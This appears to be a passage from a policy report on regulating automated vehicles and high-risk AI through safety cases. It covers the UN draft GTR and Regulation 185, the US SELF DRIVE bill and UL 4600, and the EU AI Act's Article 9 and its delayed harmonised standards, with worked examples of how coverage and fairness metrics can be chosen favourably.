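In an invented example, the company sorts driving into 4 types of road, 3 kinds of weather, 2 kinds of light and 5 kinds of road user, which makes 120 combinations. It tests all of them except the 8 that involve pedestrians or cyclists at night in heavy rain (2 kinds of road user on 4 types of road). Suppose these 8 make up 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road but 1 in 5 deaths.

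| What the company counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Combinations | 93% |
| Encounters | 99.9% |
| Deaths | 80% |

With a target of 90%, the company passes if it counts combinations or encounters and fails if it counts deaths, even though the taxi and the tests are the same in each row. Makers of NHS software can similarly choose whether to count harm per practice or across the country.

WP.29 could leave the target to the manufacturer for now but require a metric that gives more weight to situations where people are more likely to die. A company that had left out cyclists in the rain would then at least have to report a low figure. Setting the weights would require accident data from the place where the taxi will operate, and some cities will not have much.

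Assessors can order confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's results. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains how to choose the scenarios based on the feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor may also consider the manufacturer's claims. With fixed pass/fail tests, a company could design its taxi for a list of 20 scenarios, but not if it does not know which ones the assessor will pick. Under the draft GTR, though, each country could decide whether to run confirmatory tests.

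China's representative told GRVA, the working party that drafted the rules, that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds further and more detailed provisions to fit the national regulatory system. The GTR allows such additions, but if several large markets make different ones, manufacturers will again have to meet a separate set of rules in each.

### Guidance and standards

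Much of what "reasonable" means in practice will come from a Guidance and Interpretation Document, which GRVA sent to WP.29 in November 2026. It explains the terms, discusses what evidence manufacturers should provide, and is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The May draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), introduces no new obligations.

WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The Regulation will probably have been in force for more than a month by then. Some countries had asked to finish the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their own consultations.

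Guidance can change what manufacturers do even when it adds no obligations. Once the taxis are on the road, the company must report performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that a problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows such a risk (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also count problems that exceed expected variability or acceptable degradation.

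Suppose the taxis start to brake late for 1 cyclist in 500, when the company had expected 1 in 5,000, and so far nobody has been hurt. Under the wider wording, the company would probably have to report this. Under SAE's wording, it could do its analysis first and conclude that there was nothing to report, and the regulator might then learn about the problem from a crash.

Technical standards supply some of the engineering detail. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and appears in BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). Another standard gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it applies only to limited-access highways, so it was not written for city taxis. It also excludes misuse,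 the user interface and cybersecurity.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the rules on safety management overlap heavily with ISO standards that its members already follow. It asked NHTSA to accept compliance with those standards wherever they cover the same subject. This would work much like the EU's presumption of conformity. It makes sense for managing suppliers or random hardware faults, where engineers have decades of experience. It would make less sense for coverage in cities until a standard for that exists.

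WP.29 can also set details in the rules that were previously left to the manufacturer. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed to define more closely when someone is ready to take back control of a car. The person would have to be physically in a position to drive and to have responded appropriately to the handover. The present text requires the person to be touching the steering wheel and looking at a single area relevant to driving. The proposals would drop the steering wheel requirement and let the person look at several such areas.

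### Audits and reports after approval

The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. The safety management system has to undergo periodic internal and external audits. Every vehicle needs a recorder for safety-related data, and the manufacturer has to monitor its fleet, investigate what goes wrong and revise its list of hazards. Consumer Reports describes several levels of reporting in the draft GTR, from prompt notification of critical events to periodic reports on trends.

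Reporting after sale matters more for a driverless vehicle than for a conventional car, because there is so little evidence beforehand. If 1,000 taxis go into service, they will drive their first 300 million miles in five and a half years, whether or not anyone studies how they perform. With good reports, the authority can find out in the first year if, for example, pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed in the safety case.

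Fatal crashes are too rare to show this, so manufacturers need earlier warning signs, such as the safety performance indicators that Adler and Klaes recommended. The European Commission has tested some on a database of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It found that following distance was slightly better than time to collision for distinguishing crashes from normal driving.

Consumer Reports adds that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. It also wants reports to include whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether a remote operator was helping. Otherwise a company could keep its crash rate low by having remote operators take over at every difficult junction, and nobody outside the company would know how well its vehicles drive by themselves.

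Carmakers fear having to file too many reports. The draft GTR counts an injury that needs "medical attention", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that this could include someone who buys a plaster at a pharmacy. Another threshold is whether the vehicle had to be towed, but minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car. These are fair criticisms of the wording, but they don't justify reporting less about the cyclists for whom the taxi braked late.

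The association also points out that the draft does not specify how often audits happen, who is qualified to do them, or whether one country will accept another's. An external audit every five years by someone who has never worked on machine learning might meet the requirement. An audit that mostly inspects paperwork should not reassure anyone after the Nimrod crash.

### One approval for many countries

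Under the 1958 agreement, an authority that approves the taxi does so on behalf of the other parties that apply the Regulation. That works well for headlamps, because two laboratories that measure the same lamp will get nearly the same result. But two authorities may read the same safety case and reach different decisions. One could accept 93% of combinations as reasonable coverage, and the other could refuse approval because nobody had tested cyclists in the rain.

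A manufacturer that can choose where to apply has a reason to choose the least strict authority. Stricter authorities then have to accept cars that they would have rejected.

A country that accepts an approval from abroad may also lack the staff to notice a mistake in it. In January 2026 Switzerland asked GRVA whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities applied to those that receive a foreign approval. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means small countries need not hire specialists in machine learning, but a poor decision by one authority could spread to countries where nobody can question it.

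Traffic law makes the problem worse, because an authority in one country may have to judge whether a car obeys the rules of another and matches a careful driver there. Proposals in GlobalAutoRegs for the related UN rules on automated lane keeping would have manufacturers summarise their tests and their assessment of traffic rules for each territory in which the system can operate. The approving authority would give at least 30 days' notice beforehand to the other authorities, which could use the agreement's dispute procedure. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share documents.

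Thirty days is a short time to read a safety case, but it is much better than finding out afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that the list of further work on Regulation 185 itself includes a review of mutual recognition. GRVA has also set up workshops where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chaired the first on 15 October 2026, and OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, provided the secretaries.

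Workshops will help only if the participants discuss real decisions. Carmakers may resist that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doesn't want an authority's assessment of one system to be influenced by anything it learned from a competitor's. This protects trade secrets, but comparing systems is one of the few ways to give "reasonable" a stable meaning. An assessor who has seen three companies test how their vehicles respond to cyclists at night in the rain knows that such tests are feasible, and should be allowed to ask a fourth company why it didn't run them. The authorities could at least share their reasons for rejecting a safety case, with the company's name and design details removed.

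### The American consultation

In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in mainly when it finds a defect or a breach of its standards. Those standards must be objective, so the GTR would be difficult to turn into one. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text could still influence American regulators and manufacturers.

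The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the adoption of the GTR and called the safety case a valuable tool. It opposed a review before sale, arguing that NHTSA has no legal power to carry one out and that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR expects. It also pointed out that the draft had no deadline for decisions and no way to appeal. The association wanted NHTSA to check documents and concentrate on vehicles already on the road.

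The association complained that the rules are both too vague and too prescriptive. These complaints are largely compatible, because the draft GTR is vague about results, such as how safe a careful driver is, but quite specific about process, such as who may work on the simulation. A manufacturer could follow every step and still not know whether it will pass. However, the association also wanted more freedom in how to structure the argument, which would make cases harder to compare.

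By contrast, AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asked NHTSA to require advance approval, independent third-party review, updates based on experience and a public summary of each safety case. It also favoured mutual recognition but insisted that vehicles obey state and local traffic law. These positions are compatible only if someone checks each vehicle against local law after another country has approved it.

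Consumer Reports made the clearest argument for independent review. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if only the manufacturer decides whether its case is good enough. It also opposed letting a safety case exempt manufacturers from existing vehicle standards. In its 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported, and 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to check whether an automated vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver does.

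A vision test could support the GTR's sub-claim on perception. A self-certifying manufacturer would have something objective to certify, as the carmakers asked, and NHTSA could repeat the test on a car bought from a dealer. The test would not show that the taxi slows down beside parked vans, so the manufacturer would still need the rest of the safety case.

The carmakers' concern about capacity is reasonable, since few authorities can have much experience with cases like these, and a rushed review by people who do not understand the system would be worth little. But the British offshore regulator finished reviewing a whole industry's safety cases within two and a half years of a new law. NHTSA could start with vehicles that carry no human driver, because they have no one to correct a software mistake.

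The carmakers also worry that the rules would produce a detailed record of every hazard a company knew about, which a victim's lawyers could demand in American courts after a crash. The association asked for protection against internal safety analyses being used as admissions. Without any protection, engineers might avoid writing down their doubts, which would make the safety case worse. But too much protection would let a company record that its taxis fail to detect cyclists in the rain, sell them anyway, and keep the document out of court. A narrower rule could protect an analysis only if the company had given it to the regulator before the crash and acted on its findings.

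NHTSA has so far chosen to issue voluntary guidance on automated driving. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on updating that guidance, and the updated version may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, six months after Regulation 185 is expected to become binding elsewhere.

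## The US SELF DRIVE bill

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) would require a safety case for every driverless vehicle sold in the United States, but it would not require anyone in government to read it. Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the bill in the House on 5 February 2026. It had not become law by early December.

### What the manufacturer would have to write

The bill bars a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle that has one, unless it "has developed a safety case". The top-level claim is that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The case must include:

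- the hardware and software, including sensors, brakes and backups
- the ODD, and how the system drives within it
- the engineering methods, including each hazard analysis
- an analysis of how safely the system performs, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used
- how the system anticipates and responds to a potential crash
- any lights or messages that warn other road users when the vehicle brings itself to a stop
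- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies

The competencies resemble the sub-claims in UN Regulation No. 185. For example, the system must be able to obey traffic law, stop safely when necessary, and respond appropriately to pedestrians and cyclists. The list also includes school buses. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, has faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

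This is much more specific than simply requiring a safety case, but the claims in the case only have to "support the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the risk is reasonable. Nobody else has to agree with that conclusion before the vehicle goes on sale.

NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this duty into a vehicle safety standard that requires a safety case for each version of a driving system. The bill doesn't define a version, so a company that updates its software every few weeks could not tell whether each update needs a new case. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

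### A dangerous taxi with a compliant case

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless taxi for city streets. It stages 200 encounters in which a dummy steps out from behind a parked van, and the taxi hits the dummy in 8 of them, or 1 in 25. The company's acceptance criterion allows up to 1 in 20, so the taxi passes. In its safety case, the company defends this criterion by arguing that no driver can avoid everyone. The rest of the safety case is accurate and complete.

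If people step out like this once every 100,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 150 miles a day will encounter about 550 such people a year and hit 22 of them. American drivers on average injure or kill one or two pedestrians over the same distance. City streets are more dangerous than the average road, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

NHTSA could argue that the risk is unreasonable, and that hitting 1 person in 25 is not an appropriate response to pedestrians. This argument would be strong, but the bill contains no figure that the taxi fails to meet. NHTSA would also have to ask for the document first, and the taxis would be on the road in the meantime.

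The bill's top-level claim is specific enough that this taxi violates it on any ordinary reading. The weakness is that the company chooses the acceptance criterion, and could do so even after seeing the test results. Legislators could at least require companies to file their criteria with NHTSA before testing.

The introduced bill also cites the wrong paragraph. It requires the manufacturer to address the competencies in paragraph 5, but they are in paragraph 4, and paragraph 5 is about a report to Congress. Read literally, the bill does not require the safety case to cover the competencies, though a court would probably correct the mistake.

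### How a safety case displaces a state ban

The federal government has traditionally set vehicle safety standards, while states license drivers and local governments regulate the use of roads. Axios' *Future of Mobility* describes how driverless cars have blurred these roles. Under the bill, a state could not prohibit the sale of a driverless vehicle, "in whole or in part", once its manufacturer had developed the required safety case.

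Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that the bill reverses the usual purpose of overriding state law, which is to let federal safety rules work without conflict across the country. Under the bill, a safety case would displace state law even if no federal rule on driverless performance existed. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

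Brooks was criticising a January draft, and some of his other complaints do not apply to the introduced bill. He feared that states would lose control of traffic law, insurance and vehicle registration, but the bill expressly preserves their power over all three. Under the bill, complying with the safety case duty also does not exempt a company from common law liability. The January draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* included a bracketed clause that treated the driving system as the driver. Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues (2026) objected to it in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* because nobody can fine software or suspend its licence. The introduced bill omits the clause.

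The same letter warned that companies could still make customers take disputes to private arbitration, and the introduced bill doesn't prevent this. A passenger who had accepted such terms might never get to court, but a pedestrian would not have accepted any, so the company would face more legal risk from the 22 people its taxis hit.

Brooks's main objection still applies. A state could argue in court that a safety case is too poor to displace its ban, but the bill gives the state no right to see the safety case beforehand. The state would also lose its ban before NHTSA's 2027 standard is in place.

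Supporters argue that the country needs one set of rules. The Washington Examiner's *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) contrasts a national framework with a confusing patchwork of state laws, and raises the prospect of a law that would save more than 30,000 lives a year. Preventing that many of the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads would require driverless cars to replace most human driving and be far safer than human drivers, and the bill alone would achieve neither.

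The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is more convincing, because a company can't design a different car for every state, and few states have engineers who could judge one. But it supports replacing fifty state decisions with one federal decision, and the bill doesn't require a federal decision.

Supporters could also point out that manufacturers currently need no safety case. Under the bill, NHTSA could demand one after a bad crash, and victims' lawyers probably could too. Congress could keep these benefits and answer Brooks by overriding a state's ban only after NHTSA has received the safety case and had, say, 90 days to object. The carmakers' association says NHTSA has no legal power to review vehicles before sale, but Congress could grant that power in the same bill.

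### What the substitute changed

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, offered a replacement text dated 8 February, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Introduced bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
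| Reference to the competencies | Wrong paragraph | Corrected |
| Safety management, control of software changes, monitoring in service | Not mentioned | Optional parts of the case |
| State powers it preserves | Traffic law, registration, insurance, vehicle sales and others | Also vehicle operation, where this is unrelated to the driving system's design, construction or performance |
| Crash reports | Fatal crashes, those that send someone to hospital, and some others | Also any crash with a police report, and whether the vehicle had left its ODD |
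| When NHTSA sees the case | On request | On request |

The change to the top-level claim probably makes little difference, even though the new wording looks weaker, because existing law already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. The optional parts make no difference either, because a manufacturer can include them in its safety case anyway. Both changes largely restore wording from the January draft.

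The clause on vehicle operation is more useful to states, although it has limits. A city could probably decide where taxis may pick up passengers. But if it banned taxis from streets near schools because they fail to stop for buses, the manufacturer could argue that the ban concerns the driving system's performance.

### Whether an argument can be objective

Federal law requires NHTSA to state its vehicle safety standards in objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 case about a standard for airbags and similar devices, a federal appeals court held that this means a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and compliance must depend on instruments rather than people's opinions. The standard failed because its specification for crash-test dummies was too loose about details such as neck flexibility, so two dummies could both meet the specification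 and give different results.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, takes a similar view of new rules for driverless cars. He told Bloomberg, in the story Claims Journal carried, that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

A duty to argue well can hardly offer that certainty. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether hitting 1 pedestrian in 20 is reasonable, and no measurement would settle it. If NHTSA's standard required a sound argument, a court might well strike it down. Requiring a document with certain sections would be safer, because anyone can check whether the sections are there. The bill steers NHTSA toward this approach by letting it set "objective content requirements". But checking only for sections would encourage the kind of paper compliance that failed on the Nimrod.

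The objectivity rule binds only NHTSA's standards, so it would not apply to the ban on selling without a safety case, which is in the bill itself. However, NHTSA's 2027 standard would override the ban's requirements wherever the two conflict, so it could replace a demanding statutory duty with an easier one.

Parts of a safety case can meet the objectivity test. NHTSA could specify the dummy, the taxi's speed, the distance and the number of runs, and require every manufacturer to report how often its vehicle hits the dummy. It could then set a limit on that rate. Morrison is planning a similar approach that does not depend on the bill, using a list of "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure performance.

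Deciding whether the company has thought of all the important hazards would still require judgement. For that part of the case, Congress could give NHTSA the power to grant or refuse a licence. The agency would then have to give reasons for its decisions, but it would not have to reduce the whole argument to a measurement.

### Borrowing definitions from SAE

The bill's safety case duty starts at Level 3 of J3016, an SAE document that sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives, and a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no human help within the conditions it is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

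The bill names the April 2021 edition of J3016, so SAE could not change the law by publishing a new edition. When SAE releases a definition, NHTSA would have 180 days to publish a review of how clear and objective it is. When SAE revises a definition, NHTSA would have 120 days to decide whether to revise the legal one. If NHTSA declined, it would have to notify SAE, and the existing legal definition would stay in force.

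This is a good way to borrow from a standard because the law can keep up without a new act of Congress, and a public official decides on each change. But NHTSA may have to decide on a revision 60 days before its review is due. The bill also defines many terms itself while requiring NHTSA to use SAE's definitions of the same terms, which invites disputes if the two differ.

Definitions can determine who has to write a safety case. Under J3016, a system's automation level depends on how the manufacturer intends people to use it. A company could avoid the duty by selling much the same technology under a Level 2 label and telling drivers to watch the road. Brooks calls this the "Level 2 Loophole" and says that Level 2 vehicles have been implicated in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3 to 5 combined. This means that the bill leaves out most of the harm so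 far, but it doesn't show that Level 2 vehicles are more dangerous per mile, because there are far more of them on the road.

Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers "driving modes" to SAE's levels, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. A law based on modes could start from what the person in the car has to do at a given moment, which is harder to change by giving the system a different label.

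### What UL 4600 would add

Koopman was the main author of UL 4600, a standard for safety cases for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It contains long lists of topics for a safety case to address and mistakes to avoid, but does not prescribe particular sensors or a maximum crash rate. Some topics are compulsory, while a developer can leave out others if it gives a good reason. The standard also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators.

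If the law required UL 4600, the taxi company would have to consider hazards its engineers might have forgotten. Someone who did not write the safety case would have to assess it. Once the taxis were in service, the company would have to measure how often people step out, and update the case if the rate differed from what it had assumed. The substitute makes similar monitoring optional.

Developers might still be able to use the criterion of 1 in 20 after these changes. UL 4600 requires them to justify the risk they accept, but doesn't limit that risk. An assessor could challenge the justification, though the company would normally choose and pay the assessor. NHTSA would still see the safety case only on request, and the case would still override state bans, unless Congress changed those clauses too.

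NHTSA might also struggle to make UL 4600 compulsory through a safety standard, because compliance depends on an assessor's judgment rather than a measurement. Congress could avoid this problem by putting the requirement in the statute. It could name an edition of UL 4600 and have NHTSA review later ones, as the bill does for J3016.

Relying on companies to volunteer looks less promising. Brooks warns that any company can ignore a voluntary standard at any time. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for driverless vehicles. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that industry comments suggested few companies would have taken part.

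In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman warned Congress that issuing overly permissive rules too early might serve the industry's short-term desires but not the public interest. He also said the Department of Transportation needed a mandate from Congress to act on a safety framework it had proposed in December 2020, according to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The 2026 bill would give the department a mandate, but it seems permissive in the way he warned about, because nobody would have to review the safety case.

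### Where the bill stands

Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no. She still expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually. Earlier versions from 2017 and 2021 failed. Congress might fold this one into its next big transport funding bill, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

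So far it has not. In May the committee approved another vehicle safety bill for that package, but left out major provisions on driverless vehicles. The House transport committee approved its own part, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) that this act has a separate safety case duty for commercial vehicles such as lorries and buses. Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. That claim is easier to check against crash data than "no unreasonable risk", provided the comparison is with human drivers on similar roads.

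The full House never voted on BUILD America 250. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), written in November for a campaign group that opposes the act, said a vote was unlikely before the new Congress in January. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the time a new Congress begins, so Latta or someone else would have to reintroduce the SELF DRIVE bill.

*Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transport committee, has said next year's talks will not start from scratch. The safety case duty for commercial vehicles therefore has a fair chance of returning. The duty for cars is less likely to return through those talks, because the Energy and Commerce Committee handles car safety standards and could not agree on them.

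## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document most of what goes into a safety case, but it does not require the safety case itself. It relies on technical standards for much of the detail, and those standards are late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

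*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires a third party to assess. Or it may fall in an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment.

Many systems in the second group threaten people's rights rather than their physical safety. For example, software that ranks job applicants might rank a qualified woman too low because her CV has a two-year gap. She wouldn't be physically injured, but she may lose the job and never find out why.

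### What the provider has to do

The Act places most of the duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give users the information they need. Machinery engineers follow much the same order under EN ISO 12100.

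The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This is stricter than the SELF DRIVE bill, which would let a carmaker choose its acceptance criterion after seeing the results. Articles 10 to 15 add requirements on data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Under Article 11, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets all these requirements. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, descriptions of the training data, signed test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. Article 17 requires a quality management system, which sets out how the whole company handles design, testing, data and incidents.

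### Acceptable by whose measure

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgment or how to measure acceptability.

The phrase comes almost word for word from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation also requires manufacturers to weigh the risks against the benefits to the patient, but Article 9 contains no such comparison. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists this omission among the reasons to doubt that the Act is truly based on risk. A surgeon can say what a patient gains from a risky implant, but what should count as a benefit of the ranking software is less clear, since the employer saves the time and the applicants bear the risk.

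Article 9 of the Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2023, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable if read narrowly, and preferred a European Parliament amendment that introduced reasonableness. The final text instead refers to what is "technically feasible". In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2025) proposes interpreting that text to include reasonableness. This would bring Article 9 close to the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test for British offshore platforms, but Article 9 would lack the decades of court decisions that support ALARP.

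Legislators have thus left the measure of acceptable risk to the standards committee, which may in turn leave it to providers. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the standard for Article 9 does the same, the provider of the ranking software will decide how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject.

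A public authority can later disagree that a system complies with the Act. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), market surveillance authorities that suspect a breach can demand detailed documentation, including the system's code. Article 82 even lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power is useful, but an authority will probably use it only after the system has ranked many people. Authorities may also reach different conclusions. Micklitz and Sartor expect hundreds of national authorities to be involved, and propose using AI to handle communication between them.

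Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes from the assessment any risk that cannot reasonably be reduced in these ways, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

### Article 9 as a claim tree

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for safety cases. Claims go in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms, evidence in circles, and assumptions and justifications in ovals. Because reasoning steps have their own shape, a missing one is easier to notice than in prose. Fraunhofer IKS includes a GSN example in its white paper on the Act.

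Hayama, Yamagata, Nishihara and Matsuno applied Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to the Act in *A GSN-based requirement analysis of the EU AI Regulation* (2025). Lee, Zhu and colleagues classify that analysis, along with 111 other studies, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They find that it uses several kinds of argument, including estimated risk, comparison with another system and conformity with standards, and that its evidence comes from tests, expert judgement and experience in use. On that reading, following a standard is only one way to argue that a system meets the Act.

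For the ranking software, the main duties in Article 9 give roughly this tree, with one sub-claim taken from Article 14 on human oversight:

- Top-level claim: the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable.
  - Reasoning step: *the Act does not give one.*
  - Sub-claim on hazards: the provider has identified the known and foreseeable risks.
  - Sub-claim on design: it has reduced them as far as technically feasible.
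  - Sub-claim on oversight: recruiters can notice and override a bad ranking.
    - Assumption: recruiters have time to read applications near the bottom of the list.
  - Sub-claim on information: employers know what the software does badly.
  - Sub-claim on testing: the software meets the thresholds that the provider set in advance.
    - Evidence: signed test reports.

All five sub-claims could be true even if the software rejects far too many qualified women, because the best feasible design may not be good enough. The Act contains a strong version of Adler and Klaes's effort claim, but their rate claim would depend on a threshold that the provider chooses.

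The provider also chooses what to measure. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a set of jobs, and 100 of the men and 120 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 100 people. The provider has decided in advance that women's rate must be at least 0.8 times men's, a rule of thumb from American employment guidance.

| What the provider measures | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
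|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants shortlisted | 55 of 500 (11%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 0.82 |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 44 of 55 (80%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 44 of 100 (44%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 0.68 |

The software passes on the first two measures and fails on the third, the one a qualified applicant would care about. Setting the threshold in advance does not stop a provider from choosing a favorable measure, because an experienced provider can guess which one its product will do best on.

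The documentation has to demonstrate compliance with Articles 8 to 15, but a second reasoning step is missing, the top-level argument that compliance protects people. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* considers it an open question whether meeting the requirements will provide the protection that the Act is meant to give. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) tries to recover part of the argument by working out which risks each requirement addresses, since the Act mostly leaves those risks implicit.

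The omission matters to engineers as well as lawyers. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software. Of the 255 studies in the review that reported a challenge, 96 named the abstractness of regulations. Much as Adler and Klaes did, KANBrief (2022), from the German occupational safety commission, recommended that regulation focus on the claims near the top of the tree. The Act states the top claim but gives no acceptance criterion for it.

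### Who checks the documentation

Under Article 43, the provider of the ranking software checks its own work through a procedure called internal control, which applies to most Annex III systems. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

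The rule is stricter for biometric systems such as face recognition, whose providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, must assess the system. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law governing the product requires.

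The odd result is that a provider that ignores the standards has to convince an outside assessor if its product is face recognition, but not if it is hiring software.

Self-assessment is more worrying because the requirements are hard to verify. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) finds a persistent gap between the Act's legal requirements and the technical means of checking them, and names fairness, robustness and transparency as principles that are hard to turn into measurable tests. Fairness is the main requirement at stake in the table above.

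### The late standards

Under Article 40, harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on ten topics by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divided most of the work among these drafts:

| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
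| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18229, part 1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229, part 2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

The committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the work by having small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by skipping the usual final vote on drafts that did well in public consultation. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. AIST (2025), a Japanese research institute, reported in December 2025 that the quality management draft had reached public consultation. The risk management draft matters more for the gap in Article 9. The Commission must still cite each finished standard before the presumption applies.

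Some of the delay was predictable. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act became law, so the drafters had to work from a text that was still changing. They also need to reach consensus on subjects where engineers have no settled practice. A speaker quoted in the SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by a British club for safety engineers, said one current problem is uncertainty about which standards companies will need.

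The European AI Office (2025) still expected the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were available, and no later than those two dates. Legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards exist.

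According to Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, the postponement does not cover Articles 40 to 49, which have applied since August 2026. The procedures for recognising standards and assessing systems are therefore in force before the requirements they support.

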